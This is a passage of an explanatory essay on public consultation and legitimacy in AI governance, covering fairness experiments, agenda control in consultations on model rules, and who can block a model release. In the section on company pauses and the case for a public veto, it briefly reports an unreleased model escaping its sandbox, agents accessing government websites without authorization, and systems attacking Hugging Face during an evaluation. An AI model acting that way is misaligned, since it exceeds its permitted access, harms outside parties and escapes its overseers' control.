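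This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers asked about everything in a single survey. Conflict might have made people stop speaking up, rather than the reverse. But the finding suggests that a company that ignores one consultation on its AI may get fewer useful answers to the next, and it could mistake people's silence for satisfaction.

### Getting what you want

Whether people accept a decision usually depends more on the outcome than on the procedure. In 2019, Swedish political scientists published 27 experiments on how people react to collective decisions. In 18 of them, people read about a made-up decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave high school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers varied how the decision was made,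 for instance by a vote of everyone affected, by elected representatives or by experts.

They then separated the effects of the procedure from the effects of getting the preferred outcome:

Effect of procedure on acceptance = a × b

Effect of outcome on acceptance = (c × b) + d

A better procedure raises people's sense of fairness by a, and each unit of that increase raises their acceptance of the decision by b. A favorable outcome also makes the procedure seem fairer, by c, and raises acceptance directly, by d. If a and c are both 0.2, b is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the procedure adds 0.1 to acceptance (a × b) and the outcome adds 0.2 (c × b + d).

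In the experiments, getting the preferred outcome consistently affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. In 25 of the 27, people also thought the procedure was fairer if they liked the result. So a survey finding that people who accept a decision also consider it fair may partly reflect how many of them got the outcome they wanted.

Most of these comparisons were between a vote by everyone and a decision by somebody else, which is a much bigger difference than whether people were consulted. In a further test with 1,001 Swedish adults, deciding whether to ban begging by local referendum instead of by council barely changed acceptance. But when experts decided what a class would do with its money, letting the pupils discuss it first made the process seem fairer, though discussion made no clear difference when the class was going to vote. Having a say may matter most to people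 who have no other power, as is the case for everyone an AI company consults.

### When a government rejects its panel's advice

Most people only hear about consultations, so Van Dijk and Lefevere studied how the wider public reacts to citizens' panels, in which randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. In 2020, they showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, a made-up newspaper article about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, people read that a panel of 50 citizens had made two non-binding recommendations and that the government had adopted both, one or neither. In other versions, the government decided without a panel.

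In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) ran a similar experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, about a proposal to pay every adult €200 a week. They first asked participants for their opinion, then told all of them that the final decision had gone the other way. Some participants read that a citizens' panel had agreed with the decision, and others read that a panel had sided with them against it. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

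The table gives the change in points, on seven-point scales in Belgium and scales from 0 to 10 in Ireland. The first two rows compare a process that included a panel with one that did not:

| | Fairness, Belgium | Acceptance, Belgium | Fairness, Ireland | Acceptance, Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's advice followed | +0.64 | +0.45 | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Panel's advice rejected | −0.64 | −0.53 | +0.45 | No clear effect |
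| Referendum instead of parliament | Not tested | Not tested | +1.47 | +1.15 |

In Belgium, a government that set up a panel and rejected its advice did worse than one that never asked. Even people who liked the measures the government chose thought the process was less fair. Adopting one of the two recommendations also seemed to reduce support slightly, although Van Dijk and Lefevere had not planned to test that comparison and were cautious about it. OpenAI adopted only some of the proposals from its 2025 survey, so by this evidence it may have gained less goodwill than if it had written the rules alone.

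In Ireland, rejecting the panel's advice did no such damage. People who agreed with the advice and saw it rejected still rated the process as somewhat fairer than did people who read about a decision made without a panel. When parliament overruled the panel, the gain in perceived fairness was too small to distinguish from zero, but there was no sign of a backlash.

The two countries' experience with citizens' assemblies might explain this. Ireland had held several state-run assemblies, and its politicians had acted on some of their proposals but not others, so Irish people may have expected politicians to reject a panel's advice sometimes. Flanders had held few, and people there may have taken the panel as a promise to follow its advice. People may also find it consoling that a panel agreed with them, and the panel had agreed with every Irish participant who read about its advice being rejected.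 Neither team tested these explanations. If expectations are the reason, AI companies should probably worry more about the Belgian result, since few people have much experience of being consulted by an AI company.

The Irish data also contain some of the best evidence that control matters to people who lose. A referendum raised their acceptance of an unwelcome decision about three times as much as involving a panel did on average. But a veto held by a thousand selected people would not give everyone a vote the way a referendum does. And research cited by Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making* found limited public support for letting citizens' panels make binding decisions.

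### What makes the difference

Whether people believe that somebody listened explains much of the disagreement among these results. The students in the 1990 experiment had no reason to suspect the experimenter, but the participants in the money game could see that the other person was taking $17 for himself. Esaiasson, a political scientist, and his co-authors used a survey experiment and a real case to find out which responses to the public work best. People rewarded politicians who listened and explained themselves more than those who followed majority opinion, but only if they were convinced that the politicians had paid attention, and people on the losing side were hard to convince.

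Explaining a decision may help most with the people least inclined to believe the explanation. Goovaerts and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations can make even the losers more willing to accept a decision, and they planned two experiments in Belgium to test whether this holds when a government rejects a panel's advice. In a Finnish study of almost 3,000 people, reading a real citizens' jury's recommendations on climate policy and the reasons for them increased trust in the jury. OpenAI's explanation of why it turned down political messages tailored to particular audiences could have a similar effect on people who read it, but someone who wanted that feature may think the company had made up its mind beforehand.

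The evidence is less clear on how much acceptance depends on whether people care about the issue. In an online experiment before a 2011 state election in Germany, people generally accepted decisions equally well no matter who made them, but wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake. Germann and colleagues expected something similar in Ireland, but found that a panel or referendum had about the same effect on people who considered the issue important as on everyone else. Trust in politicians mattered more, and the gains came mainly from people who had little trust in them.

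That could be encouraging for AI companies, because the people who distrust them most might gain the most from seeing the public involved. But the Irish participants distrusted politicians, whom voters can remove. Someone who distrusts a company because it profits from its own decisions might see its consultation as another way to make money.

No experiment published since 2024 appears to have measured whether public input makes people trust an AI company more or become more willing to accept its model's rules. *The Right to AI* reviewed projects in which people came to trust algorithms more, but those people had taken part themselves. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT would only read about other people's participation, if they heard of it at all.

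Researchers could easily adapt the Belgian and Irish designs to AI. They could tell some people that a company wrote its chatbot's political rules alone, and others that it consulted a thousand people and followed their advice, rejected it with reasons, or rejected it without explanation. They could also tell some participants that the panel could have delayed the launch. If that power made little difference to people's reactions, companies would have evidence that the public does not much mind lacking a veto. If it made a large difference, companies could no longer assume that a well-run survey is enough.

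### Why acceptance is not enough

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only perceived legitimacy. In the 1990 experiment, being allowed to comment made the procedure seem fairer even when the comments came too late to affect the decision. A company that judged its consultations by such ratings could raise them by asking people about decisions it had already made.

The Dutch healthcare managers may have benefited from something like this. The 14 who answered the survey admitted to ignoring staff input slightly more than the employees suspected. With so few managers the difference could be a fluke, but the researchers took it to mean that some employees were being deceived. They acknowledged that managers who hide that they are ignoring input can benefit from seeming to listen, though probably not for long, since employees eventually notice that nothing changes. Members of the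 public would find this harder to notice than employees who see their manager every day, because someone who answers one survey about a chatbot may never find out what the company did with it.

People also don't always respond to the features that make a process trustworthy. In the Finnish experiment, telling people who had organized the jury, who sat on it and how competent it was made no difference to their overall trust in it. A critic of AI companies would care a great deal whether a company had picked its panel's participants and written the questions. If the public reacts to a company's panel as people in the experiment reacted to the jury, a badly designed panel could win as much trust as a good one.

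Low ratings can be just as misleading. If a company refuses to offer personalized political messages and publishes good reasons for refusing, people who wanted the feature may still call the process unfair, as people often do when a decision goes against them. A company that cared only about its ratings would either give these people what they wanted or stop asking about anything it might have to refuse, and either choice could leave voters worse off.

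Being heard is a real benefit, even when it doesn't change the decision. Most people would prefer a doctor who listens to one who doesn't, even if both prescribe the same drug. This may be why the students valued speaking after the decision. But the benefit depends on someone listening, so if nobody read the survey answers, the participants who felt respected were mistaken.

Governments also benefit from acceptance in a practical way, because they need people to pay taxes and obey laws without constant enforcement. An AI company needs it much less, because its rules bind only its model. If people accept those rules more readily, the company may gain customers and face less pressure for regulation, but a candidate whom the chatbot describes unfairly gains nothing.

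Before asking participants whether a consultation was fair, researchers could show them exactly what it had changed and remind them that the launch date was never open to discussion. This could narrow the gap between perceived and normative legitimacy. If participants still called the process fair, it would at least not be because they had overestimated their influence.

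## Can opinions on a model's behavior be separated from opinions on its release?

AI companies usually ask people how a model should behave once it is in use, without asking whether they want it released. Someone who opposes the release can still say how the model should behave if it is released, but her answer then looks the same as a supporter's.

### An invented example

Imagine a company that is about to release a chatbot and has to choose between two rules on politics. Under the strict rule, the chatbot never gives an opinion on a candidate. Under the permissive rule, it gives one if the user asks. The company consults 100 imaginary people, who would rank the possible outcomes like this:

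| People | Best outcome | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 opponents | No release | Release with the strict rule | Release with the permissive rule |
| 30 conditional supporters | Release with the strict rule | No release | Release with the permissive rule |
| 15 firm supporters | Release with the permissive rule | Release with the strict rule | No release |

The company asks only which rule they prefer, and the strict rule wins by 85 to 15. The company adopts it and truthfully reports that 85% of people chose its rule. But only 45 of the 100 accept the release even with that rule. "No release" would have beaten release with the strict rule by 55 to 45 and release with the permissive rule by 85 to 15, but it lost because the company left it off the ballot. Political scientists call this agenda control, meaning that whoever chooses the options can often choose the result without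 miscounting a vote.

A different 100 people might all be happy to see the chatbot released under either rule. If 85 of them prefer the strict rule and 15 the permissive one, the survey again comes out at 85 to 15. The company can't tell from the answers which kind of public it has consulted. Surveying a million people wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 85% more precisely.

Asking only about release doesn't work either. The 30 conditional supporters' answers depend on the rule, so support for release is 45 if people expect the strict rule and 15 if they expect the permissive one. To learn what people want, the company has to ask about the rule and release together, for instance by having everyone rank the three outcomes.

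*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that covered both kinds of question, about AI that could have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, members of the public averaged 1.43 on the statement that developers should put safeguards in place now, but only 0.20 on the statement that developers should never build such systems. At least a quarter clearly agreed with the second statement, and at least a quarter clearly disagreed. A survey about safeguards alone would have found broad agreement and missed this split. AI researchers were much more opposed to a ban, averaging −0.70. If company staff share the researchers' views, the people who write the consultation's remit may not see why anyone would want to reject the product.

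### What OpenAI's 80% leaves open

In OpenAI's 2025 survey, people's rankings of four possible answers matched its model's reading of the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI said that participants "largely agree with the Spec". But a daily user of ChatGPT and someone who wants it shut down could easily rank the four answers in the same order. If a user hints at suicide, for example, both would probably prefer the answer that picks up on the hint. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how many participants supported ChatGPT's release.

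OpenAI recognized a smaller version of this problem when it noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Someone can pick the best of four erotic replies and still want the company to withhold erotica until it can reliably tell adults from children.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, however, says that such consultations help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used" and of how its behavior is shaped. The survey gives some support to the claim about behavior, since OpenAI changed the Model Spec, but very little to the claim about use, because OpenAI didn't ask whether people wanted the model used.

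National polls come closer to that question. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 American adults said in September that AI was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These polls measure opinion on the pace of AI as a whole, and someone who finds it too fast may still want next month's chatbot. They also suggest an option missing from the invented example, releasing the model later. Someone who wants the company to wait until after an election can't express that by choosing a rule or voting yes or no on release.

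### Answers that the organizers ruled out

Participants sometimes raise the question of release even when nobody has asked about it. Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a consultation of 1,000 Americans whose results OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to. Participants wrote statements about what they wanted to ensure to make AI safe for the public, and voted on each other's statements. One person wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The organizers removed this statement before the vote because they could not act on it.

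The organizers had a practical reason to leave the statement out of the vote, since they wanted to find out which risks developers should test for, and no test would satisfy this person. But they could not know how the statement would have done. The organizers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the vote and participants wrote only 44, yet the five highest-ranked all came from participants.

There is some evidence that outright opposition would have lost. A statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" ranked third from the bottom. However, participants chose between two statements at a time, so someone who agreed with this one might still have voted for a more urgent worry. The Collective Intelligence Project also let participants widen the remit well beyond tests of a model. Their main concerns were oversight and governance, and the organizers extended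 their recommendations to cover both.

The same nonprofit ran the 2023 experiment with Anthropic, in which a thousand Americans wrote principles for a chatbot. Participants read that the chatbot's behavior mattered because "it will be widely used and might have a significant effect", a rationale that presupposed its release. Huang and colleagues found that in early trials without example statements, people were often confused and made out-of-scope proposals. Examples helped keep them on the topic, which the organizers had set, as organizers always do on the voting tool Polis. *Computing Consensus*, a critical study of Polis, argues that the technologists behind such tools also promote a particular idea of what democracy is.

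The moderators removed one participant's proposal that AI be "restricted from those with a criminal record", which was partly about deployment because it concerned who may use a model. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with what they removed. The proposal would be unfair to many people who have served their sentences, but the other participants had no chance to vote against it.

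The paper's appendix gives examples of statements that reached the vote and lost, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". None of these examples opposes building or releasing the chatbot. The closest is "AI should not give advice", which would have left Anthropic with a much less useful product. The organizers published their data from before and after moderation, so anyone can check the other statements for opposition.

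A new experiment at Google DeepMind had an even narrower scope. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, either by joining a discussion directly or through an AI agent that represented them. In the discussions about privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. The shares had to add up to 100%, a format the researchers chose because AI agents had agreed too readily in earlier, open-ended discussions. The final budget therefore could not reflect the view that all four priorities were irrelevant, but people generally considered the process fair.

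Anthis and colleagues suggest that such agents could deliberate on private information that companies can't readily share, which might one day include the safety evidence behind a release. But the agents had more influence when their users told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, so a public vote through agents might favor people who gave their agents more effective instructions.

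### Making the best of a settled release

The case for asking about behavior alone is that a model's rules matter to people whether or not they wanted the product. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input on generative AI's behavior is crucial because the technology is already shaping how people work and communicate and will continue to do so. In the invented example, a company that asked nobody might have chosen the permissive rule because it attracts more users, even though that is the worst outcome for 85 of the 100 people, including every opponent of the release. If the company refused to ask those opponents about the rule because they can't stop the release, they would have no say in either decision.

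Many questions about a model's behavior have the same answer whether or not one supports its release. A psychiatrist who wishes chatbots did not exist can still explain how they should respond to a suicidal teenager, and her opposition does not make her advice worse.

This argument assumes that the consultation does not make release more likely. Suppose an opponent of release puts its harm at 10 under the permissive rule and 4 under the strict one. If release is certain, a consultation that leads to the strict rule cuts the harm from 10 to 4. But suppose legislators are considering a ban, and the chance of release without a consultation is only 30%. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the consultation leads to the strict rule but also reassures the legislators, raising the chance of release to 80%, the expected harm is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. By her own estimate, the outcome is slightly worse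 than with no consultation, even though the company adopted the rule she asked for.

A company that calls its release settled has usually made that decision itself. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one because of competition with China. A company whose own leader wants to slow down can hardly present its launch date as outside its control. Still, if it held back alone, its users might move to a competitor's chatbot, perhaps one with worse rules.

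### When the rule and the release belong together

The 30 conditional supporters accepted the release only with the strict rule. If the company launches with that rule and switches to the permissive one a year later, acceptance drops from 45 people to 15. A company that relies on their acceptance therefore has to keep the rule or ask them again. So far, companies have done neither. Anthropic replaced the constitution it used in 2023, and OpenAI has moved principles to levels where users can override them.

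People may also have conditions that no behavior document can meet. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway all day and night. A rule about how a chatbot discusses politics would not protect his job. The Collective Intelligence Project classed 21 of its 136 statements as being about social and economic effects, such as lost jobs and environmental damage, and six as being about the structure of the industry, including monopolies and an arms race. Rules for a model's answers would do little about most of these concerns.

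*The urban right to AI* suggests instead that experts should handle the technical settings of AI in public spaces, while residents should have power over its objectives, its constraints and the risks they are willing to accept. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what residents would lose without the system, so on this view they must be able to discuss going without it.

A defender of separate consultations can answer that no single survey has to cover everything. Governments are better placed than a chatbot company to protect truck drivers, and a company can reasonably ask a narrow question if it treats the answer as narrow. But people may treat taking part as endorsement, as when Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation against a reindeer herder. The Americans who voted on Anthropic's principles read that they would "play a part in the decision-making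 processes at a leading AI lab". Someone who voted only on how polite the chatbot should be might not want a company to say she played a part in its decisions when it defends a launch.

### Refusing to take part

Opponents can respond by staying away, as Greenpeace did from Britain's second consultation on nuclear power. That denies the organizer their endorsement, but it also distorts the result. If all 55 opponents in the invented example refuse to answer, the strict rule still wins, by 30 to 15. But everyone left in the survey accepts the release with that rule, even though most of the public opposes the chatbot.

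It could also make the strict rule lose. Suppose there were 15 conditional supporters and 30 firm ones instead. If the opponents took part, the strict rule would win 70 to 30. Without them, the permissive rule would win 30 to 15, and the opponents would get the outcome they liked least.

Refusal works better for people whom the company can't easily replace. A well-known charity or theologian who publicly withdraws takes away some of the company's credibility, while a survey firm can replace an anonymous participant within minutes. Employees have even more leverage. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organizations abandon AI systems or never build them, discusses resistance by technology workers, who have often acted to halt AI contracts. It also describes users who opt out of AI and stakeholders who advise an organization not to build a system. Refusing to build or use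 a product puts more pressure on a company than refusing to answer its survey.

A person can also take part under protest, by choosing a rule and adding that she opposes the release. This only helps if the organizer records the objection. The Collective Intelligence Project at least quoted the statement against "dabbling in AI" in its report, but did not count how many people felt the same. An organizer could count these objections even if it can't act on them, and could report how many people declined to take part and why.

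### What the company can honestly say

In the invented example, the company can fairly say that 85% of the people it asked prefer the strict rule if it releases the chatbot. Leaving out that condition would imply that they support the product. In a policy memo about its 2023 experiment, Anthropic made suitably modest claims. It said that the method can tailor models to particular communities' needs and that it lets developers disclose in plain language the values they train a model on. Both claims could be true even if every participant opposed the release.

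A company that wants to claim support for a release must ask people about the release, and it can do so while keeping the decision for itself. But it has a reason not to ask, because in the Belgian experiment a government that asked for advice and rejected it did worse than one that never asked. In the invented example, the company would have to publish that 55 people wanted no release, along with the fact that 85 chose its rule.

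## Who can stop a release today, and should the public be able to?

A company could release a model even if its survey found that 55 of 100 people opposed the release. A few institutions could stop the release, and in 2026 OpenAI's management and the US government both held models back. Members of the public can block a release only indirectly, through governments and courts.

### Inside the companies

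OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably has the clearest formal veto. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterward that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release. Managers who expect a refusal may fix problems before the committee has to act, but outsiders can't tell whether this is happening or the committee just approves everything.

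OpenAI has also paused work on its own initiative. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. In late September, OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had concerns. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

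These pauses came at a bad time for OpenAI. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter, and investors wanted faster growth, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also described skeptics who suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse for a disappointing training run. They offered no proof, but OpenAI had not given outsiders enough evidence to rule it out.

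A company can also reorganize the staff whose warnings might lead to a pause. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of the company's directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. There is no public record of the trust stopping a release.

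The trust's control of the board was also incomplete in early October. The blogger loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. If the three directors chosen by shareholders had all wanted to launch a model, the trust's directors could not have outvoted them.

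Later that month, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust will still elect most of the board, while the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

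### A license in all but name

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a release. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's summary, the order explicitly bars the government from making this a mandatory license.

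Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These controls restrict foreigners' access to American technology. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, Americans lost access too. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

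When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the US government asked it to stagger the launch and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI complied on June 26 but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The government reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, made much the same diagnosis.

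The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it.

The government may have had good reason to act. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and Conner accepted that another administration might legitimately have done something similar. But this administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as "arbitrary" and raises the suspicion that the government acted more out of anger at the company than fear of the model. If the government had published its criteria and reasons, people could judge whether that suspicion is fair.

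The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Thorlin explains in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

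### What the European Union can block

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are new, so there is little record of their use.

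Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they launch a general-purpose model, so it may act only after people are using one. But the AI Act also bans some uses in advance. For example, employers generally may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions. With that ban, the European Parliament and the member governments ruled out a whole kind of product. No company has let participants in its consultations do that.

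### Asking a judge

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers.

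As of the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The nonprofits are asking for a great deal, because a judge would have to find that a general law on business practices prohibits work that Congress has not banned, partly on the basis of harm that has not happened yet.

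State governments have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

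A judge who granted any of these requests would be using the same kind of power that judges use to close factories that poison rivers. Critics might object that one unelected person had overruled millions of users, but the judge would have to apply laws that elected legislatures passed and give reasons that a higher court could review. The Commerce Department did not have to do this before it removed Fable.

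### Proposals for public agreement

Some proposals would make the public's agreement a condition of building certain systems at all. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define public buy-in, which could mean a steady majority in opinion polls, a referendum, or a treaty, and these could easily give different answers.

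Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. The bill has not become law. If it did, the public would express its agreement through an act of Congress, and a later Congress could lift the ban.

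Anthropic has circulated a very different bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Conner's proposal falls between the two. He suggests that Congress may need to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it discloses the restriction, courts can review it, and perhaps Congress can override it.

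| Proposal | What happens if nobody acts | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may develop superintelligence or systems with the listed traits | A later act of Congress |
| Center for American Progress | The company may release its model | A temporary restriction that the government discloses and courts can review |
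| Anthropic's draft bill | The company may release its model | Proof to a court of imminent catastrophic risk |

These defaults matter because evidence about a new model is usually unclear. If evaluators disagree about whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic's draft would probably let the company release it, because the government could not prove its case. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep a superintelligent system off the market on the same evidence.

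Anthropic's test would protect companies from orders like the one that removed Fable. But a companion chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time might never pose a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. And if the danger comes from publishing a model's weights, the government would have to prove its case before the release, when it probably has the least evidence.

### The case for a public veto

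AI can harm people who never agreed to use it. A chatbot can describe a candidate unfairly to voters, for example, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. The people who ran those sites could not have protected themselves by choosing not to use OpenAI's products.

However, a veto that covered only release would not have stopped OpenAI's systems from attacking the AI company Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an evaluation. If the public has a claim to control risks it can't avoid, that claim must sometimes cover training and testing too. That is why the nonprofits want the court to stop development as well as deployment.

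The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to give someone the power to delay a release. Suppose a model would produce benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous and producing no benefit. If the company waits a year, it will learn whether the model is dangerous but lose a year of benefits, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 90 = 81.

If the company can withdraw a dangerous model quickly, the model might do only 50 in damage. Releasing it now would have an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is slightly better than waiting. If the company publishes the weights and can't withdraw them, the damage might be 500, and the expected value falls to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which is much worse than waiting. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a delay makes more sense when a release can't be withdrawn, though not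 that the public should impose the delay.

Defenders of a public veto can answer that the company shouldn't decide alone, because it earns money from a release while others bear much of the risk. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Anthropic expects investors to value it at about $1.5 trillion, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the new pressure for profits will test its commitment to putting humanity first. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Even a sincere executive in that position may underestimate the danger.

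OpenAI's pauses show that companies sometimes act against their short-term interests. But a conflict of interest is a problem even when the person who has it behaves well. Judges step aside from cases involving their relatives because others cannot easily check whether they are being fair.

A regulator or an independent board could remove the conflict of interest without a public vote. The argument for involving the public is stronger when people agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept, because expertise alone can't settle that disagreement.

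### The case against a public veto

A release becomes harder to approve as more groups gain the power to veto it. If each of the 50 US states could block a model, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would allow it would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. A state might also threaten a veto to get a data center or a payment, whatever it thought of the model. A majority vote would prevent any single state from blocking a release, but a majority with little need for a product could still keep it from a minority who depend on it, such as blind people who use a model to describe their surroundings.

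Vetoes also favor the status quo, because they can stop a release but can't make a company release something useful. Drug regulators face a similar imbalance. If they approve a drug that kills people, the families know whom to blame, but a patient who dies while a good drug awaits approval may never hear of the drug. With AI, the status quo may be risky, because blocking a new chatbot can leave people using an older one that gives worse advice about suicide.

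Losing a model's benefits can also make people less safe. A model that finds security flaws can help hackers break into a hospital's computers, but it can also help the hospital fix those flaws first. When the government removed Fable for 19 days, it took the model from both. An opponent of release can reply that the government might give hospitals access while keeping hackers out, as it tried to do with its list of approved customers for GPT-5.6. Such a list reduces the loss but makes whoever writes it very powerful.

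Companies often point out that limits on them would not bind their competitors. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with other labs in September, but Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that agreement might be difficult. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that it won't slow its development alone either.

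This is a good objection to one company giving its users a veto while its rivals carry on. It is weaker against a law covering all of them, and weaker still against an international agreement. Until there is such an agreement, a national veto still has some value, because a government can prevent harms from models at home even if it can't stop open models spreading from abroad. Its value depends on how close the competitors are, since blocking a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

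It is also unclear who would vote. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, count any group that a system's decision materially affects as a legitimate stakeholder, which for a widely used chatbot could mean almost everyone. That definition helps a company decide whom to consult, but not how to weigh the votes of, say, a billion users against those of the translators who lose their jobs. The United States avoided this problem in June by deciding alone, and people in other countries lost access to a model without any say over the officials who made the decision.

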